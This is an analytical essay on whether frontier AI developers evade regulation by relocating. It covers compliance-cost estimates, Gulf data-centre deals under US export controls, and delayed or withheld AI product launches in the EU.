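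Relocating could also lose a developer revenue by delaying its growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than its second-quarter revenue, which implies that it earned about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If a move had set its growth back by a full quarter, it would have earned $5.2 billion less in the third quarter alone. At a 50% margin, that is $2.6 billion in lost profit, more than the present value of the duty in our example. A careful company would probably lose less time by building the new site before closing the old one, but it would pay for both in the meantime.

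The $2 billion is also a generous estimate of the saving from relocation, because it assumes that the difference in rules will last forever. Over five years, the same saving is worth about $0.76 billion. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that the new country will adopt the rule or the old one will extend its reach, the present value falls to about $0.5 billion. In the developer's calculation, this yearly risk represents the government's last move in Lancieri and colleagues' game.

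A developer pays nothing to move a data centre it has not yet built, so it only has to compare the domestic and foreign sites. If the foreign site costs $0.1 billion a year more to run but avoids a duty of $0.2 billion, the developer saves money by building there. We should therefore expect place-based rules to affect where developers expand long before any developer abandons an existing site.

### What compliance actually costs

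Published estimates for frontier developers are far below $0.2 billion a year. The most detailed is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a policy organisation that favoured binding rules. It estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft from the European Parliament, assuming that each new model would need five extra staff for a few months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality-management system. On these assumptions, compliance would add 0.07% to the roughly €2 billion cost of developing a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

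For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who is sceptical of these laws, asked several language models to read a draft of the RAISE Act and estimate the hours of work it would require. That draft required annual outside audits, which the final law does not. His *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) discusses a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, a figure that industry groups called far too low.

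*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a much higher estimate, that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, before the Act had separate duties for general-purpose models. Applying it to a €2 billion model, which would give €340 million, would be a mistake because the cost of writing documentation does not rise in proportion to the number of chips.

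| Rule | Estimated cost to one company | Source |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's 2023 draft | About €0.8 million per model at 10²⁴ FLOP; €1.4 million at 10²⁶ | The Future Society |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 draft | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year | Rinehart |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | About 333 hours a year | Commerce Department, cited by Rinehart |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | $570,000–$815,500 a year | Head of a payments company, cited by Rinehart |
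| EU AI Act, some types of AI system | Up to €400,000 | *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* |
| Invented duty used above | $200 million a year | Illustrative |

Even at $400 an hour, Rinehart's upper figure for the first year comes to only about $1.1 million.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers the state's spending, such as the cost of enforcing the whistleblower provisions. The cost to developers should be low, because the bill prescribes no standards for their disclosures, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the leading ones were already doing in published documents.

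None of these figures is very reliable. Rinehart notes that federal auditors found one official estimate of paperwork costs was as much as $270 million too low. The Future Society's estimate also leaves out delay and better security for the weights, both of which could be expensive. In our example, the new model would add $0.5 billion a year to European profit, so each month of delay would cost about $42 million, more than twenty times the estimated cost of the evaluations and paperwork combined. If compliance ever costs a frontier developer $0.2 billion a year, I expect most of that to come from delay.

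### When a threat to leave is credible

A threat to leave is credible if, once the law has passed, the company would be better off carrying it out than complying. Our developer's threat to give up Europe over a $0.2 billion duty is not credible, nor is a threat to move its existing data centres. The developer could credibly threaten to delay a product or to build its next data centre elsewhere.

A company may gain from a threat that it would never carry out, because the legislator doesn't know its costs. Suppose a legislator values a strict rule at 1 if the company stays, values a weak rule at 0, and counts the company's departure as a loss of 9 in jobs and tax revenue. If *p* is the probability that the strict rule would drive the company out, the strict rule is worth (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*. The legislator should weaken the rule if *p* is above 10%, so she should give way even if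 she is 85% sure that the company is bluffing.

Lobbying can be worthwhile for the company even with a modest chance of success. If a campaign costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of removing a duty that would cost the company $2 billion in present value, the expected gain is $400 million before subtracting the campaign's cost. The company can expect this gain even if it never considered leaving.

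A company can threaten to leave whether or not it plans to, so the threat alone should hardly change a legislator's estimate of whether it will go. Buying land or signing a long power contract abroad is better evidence, because either would be expensive for a company that was bluffing. In principle, a company that threatens to leave and then stays should lose credibility. But if the legislature weakens the bill, the company can say it stayed because of the changes, and nobody finds out whether it was bluffing.

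A company might carry out a threat to withdraw, even at a loss, to discourage other governments from copying the law. In our example, a year outside Europe costs $5 billion, so to break even, the withdrawal would have to spare the developer 25 such duties for a year, counting the European one. Accepting the loss could make sense for a brief boycott at the start of a wave of legislation, but hardly for a permanent withdrawal.

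If a company threatens to move its headquarters to escape a market-access rule, legislators can tell from the text of the law, without seeing the company's accounts, that the move would not help. To escape the rule, the company would also have to give up its customers in that market, which is much more expensive.

### What the comparison leaves out

The calculations so far treat safety duties only as a cost, but these duties might also reduce a developer's liability for harm. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident as Founders Keep* reports Anthropic's warning that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. If the duties cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion claim from 1% to 0.8%, they would save the developer an average of $0.2 billion a year, as much as they cost. Moving the headquarters might not remove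 the liability, since victims may be able to sue where the harm happened.

A government can also stop all of a developer's sales. A month without sales would cost the developer in our example about $2.1 billion in profit, slightly more than the present value of the place-based duty. After a government order on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release for fear of losing billions to a similar order. A developer that fears such orders may accept fairly expensive duties to stay on good terms with its government, or it may prefer a country where it thinks such orders are less likely.

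Time lost to competitors is harder to value in money. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models improve their successors. A developer that believes this might refuse to relocate if the move delayed training by three months, however much money it saved, but it might also pay a great deal to escape a law that delayed training. SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before initial training began, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It would also have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation, or $200 million on a $2 billion training run. SB 53 sets no such conditions on starting a run and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

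The comparison also assumes that the developer is free to leave. A home government with national-security powers over chips, model weights or the company itself might forbid the move, whatever a foreign data centre would cost.

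## Moving training abroad: the Gulf data-centre deals

American developers and Gulf governments are planning data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia large enough to train frontier models. Neither country had a law aimed at such models at the end of 2025, so these projects are possible cases of regulatory arbitrage in training. But the chips are American, and the United States controls their export. A developer that builds in Abu Dhabi must therefore comply with export rules that would not apply in Texas.

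### Stargate UAE

President Trump and his hosts announced the UAE–US AI Campus, a plan for 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, during his visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

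Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus and should cost about $30 billion. G42 is building it for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Under the 2025 plan, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the campus because of the war with Iran (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The later phases would probably be spread across several sites around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site, and the authorities were considering putting some of them underground. The first phase would stay where it is, with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

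OpenAI and its partners expected the first 200 megawatts (MW) in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes this phase as almost finished, and it was expected to start in the last quarter of the year, according to an industry report covered in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*. The report's target is to add another 250 MW each quarter after that. At that pace, Stargate UAE would reach its full gigawatt within a year of opening, and the whole 5 GW would take about five years.

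### Whether it will train frontier models

Developers use chips for training and for inference, or running the finished model to answer users. The partners have mostly described Stargate UAE as an inference site. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* emphasises that the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population, and does not mention training models there. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) describes the wider campus as a source of compute and "low-latency inferencing" for the region.

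Building a data centre near its users reduces latency, the delay before a response arrives. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal needs about 32 milliseconds to cover 2,000 miles and come back, and at least 110 for a round trip between Abu Dhabi and Virginia. Training gains nothing from being near users, so latency is a reason to choose the site only for inference. Even then it is not a very strong reason, because a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer. Demand from governments that want their data processed nearby may matter more.

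The same chips can train models, though. Humain, the Saudi company discussed below, has ordered about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 14 MW of capacity. At that ratio, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 86,000 chips. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run on the whole cluster would pass the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. In the later phases of training, a developer has the model attempt huge numbers of problems and rewards the successful attempts. Generating those attempts is inference, and the developer can spread it over distant sites. OpenAI could therefore use Stargate UAE to help train a frontier model even if it did all the pretraining in Texas.

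### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the oil company Aramco also has a 49% stake. Humain aims for 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

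Humain's chip orders are much smaller. Its expanded arrangement with Nvidia covers up to 84 MW, starting with 14 MW in the last quarter of 2026. It has set aside 50 MW of the later capacity for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Nebius, a cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at a separate site on the Red Sea, beginning in late 2027. In November 2025 Humain and xAI also announced plans for a 500 MW data centre, which would be large enough for serious training, unlike the capacity Humain has on order for 2026.

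### How much frontier compute is outside the United States

In the dataset of AI supercomputers that Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75% of the computing performance as of March 2025, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so these shares are rough, and data-centre construction since then may have changed them.

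The figures also record where the machines are but not whose models they train. Much of the foreign 25% is in China, where American frontier developers do not train, so the share of these developers' compute that is abroad is probably well below 25%.

The Gulf had 1,055.5 MW of data centres of all kinds in operation in 2026, according to Al Bayan. In September 2025, OpenAI and its partners said they had planned nearly 7 GW at Stargate sites in the United States. The first phase of Stargate UAE equals about 3% of that planned US capacity, and the full 1 GW project about 14%.

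### The rescinded limits of 2025

The Biden administration tried to cap the amount of training compute that could go abroad. In January 2025, a week before the administration left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued what became known as the AI diffusion rule. In the BIS announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule aimed to keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries.

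The rule would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, but it exempted a group of close allies that did not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Most other countries had an allocation, and BIS would normally have approved licences until a country reached its allocation and refused them afterwards.

A large data-centre company could instead apply for a single authorisation to build worldwide. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States.

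An American company with a million controlled chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put at most 70,000 in the UAE. At the ratio of chips to power used above, Stargate UAE will hold about 430,000 chips at full size. One American company would have needed more than six million chips worldwide to own all of them under this authorisation.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, including those trained abroad. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) does this by treating a foreign data centre full of American chips like a factory, with the weights as its product. A developer that trained in Abu Dhabi would have needed a licence or an exception to send the weights elsewhere.

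None of this took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Fourteen months later, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, but BIS enforced it only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China. A later administration could probably widen enforcement without writing a new rule.

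### The licences of November 2025

BIS still required a licence for chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it meets security and reporting requirements. G42 has its own compliance system for these chips, called the Regulated Technology Environment.

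If each of the 35,000 chips sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days. If the department was counting whole GB300 units, which contain two processors each, it would take about half as long. Either licence therefore allowed enough compute to train a model above the American legal thresholds, but only a small part of what Stargate UAE would need at full size.

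### The UAE rule of July 2026

The UAE gained much wider access to AI chips on 10 July 2026, when BIS changed the export regulations. The change rewarded the UAE for fighting alongside the United States against Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

BIS sorts countries into groups that affect which exports need a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule published in the Federal Register, removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It placed the UAE in group A:5 with close American partners, including South Korea and many European countries.

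BIS kept its licence requirement for shipments of the most advanced chips to the UAE and exempted only approved recipients. It does not enforce the requirement on shipments to other countries in Country Group A:5, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Some of the approved UAE recipients can also use the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception to receive other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data centre.

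| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | Other goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed | Yes | None set |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None set |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed, with favourable review | No | Not applicable |
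| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed | No | Not applicable |

Companies outside the approved groups can apply to join them, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. Anthropic is not in any of them, so it would have to apply before it could receive its own chips in the UAE without a licence.

The rule does not limit how many chips an approved company can install. Under the diffusion rule, an American developer with a worldwide authorisation could have put up to 7% of its chips in the UAE. OpenAI could now put most of its chips there without a chip licence, although BIS's separate controls on dangerous uses and users would still apply.

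Saudi Arabia has no equivalent status. Humain holds a licence that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user, the political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM. She thinks the UAE's closer defence ties and the American export-control officer stationed there help explain the difference.

### G42's deadline in April 2027

G42 and Core42 will automatically lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice of a change. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply for renewed approval. The expiry clause makes no exception if G42 does become American, so BIS would apparently still have to publish a notice.

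The rule also leaves "become U.S. companies" undefined. It could mean as little as incorporating in an American state, or it could mean selling most of the shares to Americans or putting the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate board with American control. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how seriously to take it. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to people cited by Hindustan Times, but Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring.

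If G42 became an American company, it would have trouble selling one of its main products, "sovereign AI", in which governments run AI on G42's computers while keeping legal control over it. American courts can issue warrants for data that American companies hold abroad, so G42 could no longer offer customers protection from American law. However, the UAE has invested in several American AI companies, and Microsoft is a shareholder in G42, so the American government would face pressure to renew the approval.

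If G42's approval lapsed, it would need licences for new chips, but the rule does not require it to return those it already has. OpenAI and Oracle have approvals with no end date, so they could try to import chips for Stargate UAE in their own names. They would have to show that every end user was an approved company, which could be difficult at a site that G42 had built and still helped run.

Because of the deadline, G42 might submit to more American law to keep its access to chips, even though its home country has light AI rules. Critics of regulatory arbitrage usually fear that companies will move toward lighter rules instead.

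### Why developers build in the Gulf

Building in the Gulf frees OpenAI from almost no legal duties, so a desire for lighter AI rules is a weak explanation for its part in the deals. The company is based in San Francisco and sells its models in Europe and New York, so European and state laws would apply to those models wherever it trained them. The partners also announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, four months before California's governor signed SB 53.

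The Future Society estimates compliance costs at about €1.4 million per model, which is far too little to influence the choice of a $30 billion site.

Cheap electricity explains less of the Gulf's appeal as a data-centre location than the region's marketing suggests. Data centres in Abu Dhabi pay about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the industry report in Al Bayan, while American industrial customers paid about 8 cents on average in 2024. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so the lower price would save about $88 million a year, or 0.3% of the cost of building the site.

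Getting power quickly is worth more, because billions of dollars of chips earn nothing without it. In much of the United States, large new data centres wait years for a grid connection. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to accept being cut off in grid emergencies. A pause on grid approvals, such as the one in Texas in 2026, adds to the pressure to build elsewhere. But a developer can go to another American state or generate power on site. xAI took 122 days to open its first large cluster in Memphis in 2024, partly by using gas turbines, while the first phase of Stargate UAE has taken about a year and a half.

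Grid capacity is limited in the Gulf too. On 8 November 2026, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $373 million for substations and other grid connections, enough for up to 1 GW of future capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies. The fund also agreed to lend up to $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 MW. The chips cannot run without a grid connection, but the connection is a small part of the cost. The loans come to about $0.4 million per megawatt for the grid and $11.7 million per megawatt for chips.

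Capital is probably a stronger reason to build in the UAE. Emirati investors agreed to put money into Stargate's American sites as part of the same deal. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20–30 billion OpenAI financing (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A developer that wants this money has a reason to build in Abu Dhabi even if another site would be slightly cheaper.

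Regional demand also plays a part. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE included a plan to make ChatGPT available across the country, and the company signed further agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and energy companies in November 2026. OpenAI's stated reasons for the project were wider access to AI, partnership with friendly governments and Emirati investment in the United States. It did not mention AI regulation, but a company that wanted lighter rules would be unlikely to say so.

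OpenAI would therefore very likely have made the deal even if the UAE had had the same AI laws as California, so Stargate UAE is not arbitrage of frontier-AI rules under the test used here. Faster access to power may involve some arbitrage of planning and grid rules. The site could later be used to avoid AI rules. If the United States required permits for large training runs at home, a developer with a gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi could move a run there much faster than it could build a new site. Washington could respond by attaching the same conditions to the chips.

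### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck the Bahraini site because it helped provide intelligence to the American military. According to EnterpriseAM, Amazon said in September that it could not restore resources and data that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones.

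Stargate UAE is an obvious target too. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that threatened it and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. The campus redesign includes missile interceptors and electronic jamming.

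A developer that regularly saves copies of the weights elsewhere would lose days of work rather than the model if it lost a training site. Replacing tens of thousands of chips would take longer. If there were a 2% chance each year of an attack that destroyed a fifth of a $30 billion site, the average loss would be $120 million a year, more than the saving on electricity. Developers are still building, which suggests that they expect much larger benefits from capital, customers or early access to power.

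### Data embassies and data centres in orbit

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that is under another country's law with the host's consent. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a facility in Luxembourg that local officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. Gulf states are interested in similar arrangements to protect their own data from attack, but none has a data embassy yet, according to EnterpriseAM.

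Gulf states have also offered to host foreign data. Under a law Bahrain passed in 2018, data that foreign customers store in its cloud data centres is subject to the law of their own countries. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed a Global AI Hub Law with several kinds of zone. In one, a foreign government would have its own data centre under its own law. In another, a Saudi provider would host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign country.

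These zones would do little to help a frontier developer escape regulation, because they are meant to keep a customer's home law in force after its data moves abroad. A company might try to choose a foreign country with weak laws, but that would mainly affect data access and privacy, not the duties on its models.

Data centres in orbit would also be subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, and countries must authorise and supervise the space activities of their own companies. A developer might look for a country that supervised satellites lightly, much as some shipowners register their ships in countries with lax rules. But an American company would still need American permission to launch, and would remain subject to any law that applied because of its customers or its staff on the ground.

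## Withholding products: threats to leave Europe

The EU AI Act applies to models offered in Europe wherever the developer is based, so a developer that wants to avoid the Act has to keep its models out of Europe. Companies have occasionally threatened to leave Europe altogether, but more often they have launched a product there late or without some features. Meta refused to sign a voluntary code but kept serving European customers.

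### OpenAI's threat of May 2023

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known threat in London on 24 May 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, according to *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023). He objected to the draft's "high risk" category, which carried additional safety requirements and might have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but that there were technical limits to what was possible.

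Two days later Altman tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. By then some members of the European Parliament had reacted angrily. Kim van Sparrentak, who had worked on the law, said they would not give in to blackmail. The Decoder (2023), which reported her remark, thought OpenAI had never planned to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

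Altman's threat was conditional, and the condition was never met because the final Act gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of treating them all as high-risk. Nobody found out whether OpenAI would have left under the draft, but Altman withdrew the threat about a year before the EU adopted the final text, which suggests that OpenAI had no serious plan to leave.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

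OpenAI had already blocked ChatGPT in Italy that spring, after the country's data-protection authority ordered it at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data for training and did not check users' ages.

The authority then published its conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had added an age check, a fuller privacy notice and a form for Europeans to object to their data being used for training. The company complied with the main demands in order to get back into a market that made up a small part of its business.

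A regulator forced this suspension, while in the later cases the companies chose to withhold products. OpenAI also knew what it had to do to return, which probably helps explain why the suspension was so short.

### Late and reduced products, 2023 to 2025

Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain. Ireland's data-protection regulator, which supervises Google for the whole EU, had complained that it had not seen Google's assessment of the privacy risks. Google added some privacy information and controls before the launch.

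Meta held back more. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, it paused plans to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. A month later it announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. Meta blamed uncertainty about data-protection law, not the AI Act. It still planned to release the models in Britain, where data-protection law is almost identical.

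The models came out in September 2024, and their licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the models, and Meta's text-only models remained available. Meta kept the restriction for its next generation, Llama 4, in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Meta's AI assistant for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after its American launch, at first only for text.

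Apple blamed its European delays on a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires very large platforms to open up to competitors. It launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the United States in October 2024 and brought it to European iPhones five months later. In 2025 it also delayed live translation through its AirPods earphones by about three months in the EU, citing the extra engineering the DMA required.

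OpenAI's delays were shorter. A more natural voice mode for ChatGPT reached the EU in October 2024, four weeks after it reached the United States. The video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and Britain when Fortune (2025) listed it among the delayed launches, but it arrived at the end of February 2025, after a delay of less than three months.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the DMA, Meta's to data-protection law and OpenAI's to the AI Act. The link to the AI Act is doubtful, because none of the Act's duties applied in 2024. A company might delay a product because of a future law, but it would be unlikely to launch the product a month later, before that law applied.

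### The code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they do, and Meta could expect more requests for information than the signatories. But Meta lost no European customers by refusing, so its refusal is very weak evidence of whether it would withdraw from Europe.

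### Siri AI and the missing assistants of 2026

The largest dispute of 2026 began in June, when Apple announced that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that regulators had not accepted any of its proposals. The delay also affects the Apple Watch, which needs a connected iPhone to run Siri AI.

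Siri AI can read a user's messages and files and act inside apps, and the DMA would require Apple to let other companies' assistants do the same. Apple objected that this would endanger privacy and security. It proposed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary through which other assistants would get the same features with additional safeguards, and wanted 18 months to introduce it in stages. A Commission spokesman, Ricardo Cardoso, replied that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products in the EU and that Apple had not developed a compliant solution, according to InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026).

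These positions are compatible. Apple is allowed to launch Siri AI in the EU if it gives competitors comparable access, but so far it would rather not do so on those terms.

The DMA is very probably why Siri AI has been available on Macs in the EU since September but is still unavailable on iPhones. Data-protection law and the AI Act apply to laptops as much as to phones, but the Commission has made only the iPhone and iPad operating systems subject to the DMA. Apple may still be exaggerating how hard it is to comply. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* suggests that the assistant was unfinished and lacked languages, and that the EU was a convenient excuse. German is still missing, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. But French already works on Macs, as Buzzarena's *iOS 27.3* points out, so missing languages can't explain why French iPhone users have to wait.

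In November, Apple still had not given a launch date for Siri AI on European iPhones, although it had begun to describe its talks with Brussels as constructive. Buzzarena expects a launch in 2027 at the earliest. Apple is also withholding Siri AI in China, where it says it has to work through regulatory requirements, according to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*.

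Two other assistants, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, had also launched in the United States but were largely unavailable in the EU in October, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust think tank, attributed the delays to strict European technology laws, which cover data protection, competition and AI. It is therefore unclear whether the AI Act contributed to the delays.

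The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the largest developers have mostly promised to comply. *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google said they would keep cooperating with the Commission. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to most of the leading models and was testing them. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* reports that he also said the newest models were welcome in Europe but the EU would not compromise on safety. No frontier developer appears to have withdrawn an existing model from the European market because of the Act in the four months since enforcement began.

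The main cases, dated by the threat, the regulator's order or the first launch elsewhere:

| Date | Company and product | Law blamed | Type | Delay in the EU | Changed on arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI, ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection | Suspension ordered by a regulator | 4 weeks | Yes: age check, privacy notice, objection form |
| March 2023 | Google, Bard | Data protection | Delayed launch | Almost 4 months | Yes: privacy information and controls |
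| May 2023 | OpenAI, all services | Draft AI Act | Threat of total exit | None; withdrawn after 2 days | Not applicable |
| September 2023 | Meta, AI assistant | Data protection | Delayed launch and reduced product | 18 months | Yes: text only at first |
| May 2024 | Google, AI summaries in search | EU technology rules in general | Delayed launch | 9 months | In eight countries at first |
| September 2024 | Meta, multimodal Llama models | Data protection | Withheld from EU developers | Still withheld in April 2025 | Not applicable |
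| September 2024 | OpenAI, voice mode | AI Act, according to Taylor Wessing | Delayed launch | 4 weeks | No major change known |
| October 2024 | Apple Intelligence on iPhones | DMA | Delayed launch | 5 months | Largely unchanged |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, Sora | European rules in general | Delayed launch | Under 3 months | No major change known |
| July 2025 | Meta, code of practice | AI Act | Refusal of a voluntary code | None | Not applicable |
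| September 2025 | Apple, live translation | DMA | Delayed launch | About 3 months | Largely unchanged |
| June 2026 | Apple, Siri AI | DMA | Withheld on iPhone, iPad and Watch | No launch date in November 2026 | Not applicable |
| By October 2026 | Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots | European rules in general | Delayed launch | Largely unavailable in October 2026 | Not applicable |

### How often models reach Europe late

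A list like this makes delays look more common than they are, because nobody reports that a model launched on time. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study published by the research organisation GovAI, avoids this problem by counting every release that could be found. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, as did 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

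The study found 68 cases of delay or non-release. This total apparently counts the EU and Britain separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 releases add up to about 67. The study tentatively lists regulation as the main cause in 56 cases, and factors such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages in nine. If so, regulation delayed or prevented 56 of 750 possible launches, or about 7.5%.

Data protection was the main regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video faced more trouble than text models. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data end two months before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

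Britain, which kept data-protection law much like the EU's after leaving, provides a rough comparison for the effect of enforcement. About 15 fewer releases were delayed or never arrived there than in the EU. The study attributes this difference to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Meta's decision to offer its multimodal models in Britain but not in the EU fits this explanation. The explanation suggests that regulators could have prevented some of the delays by giving clear guidance sooner, without weakening the law.

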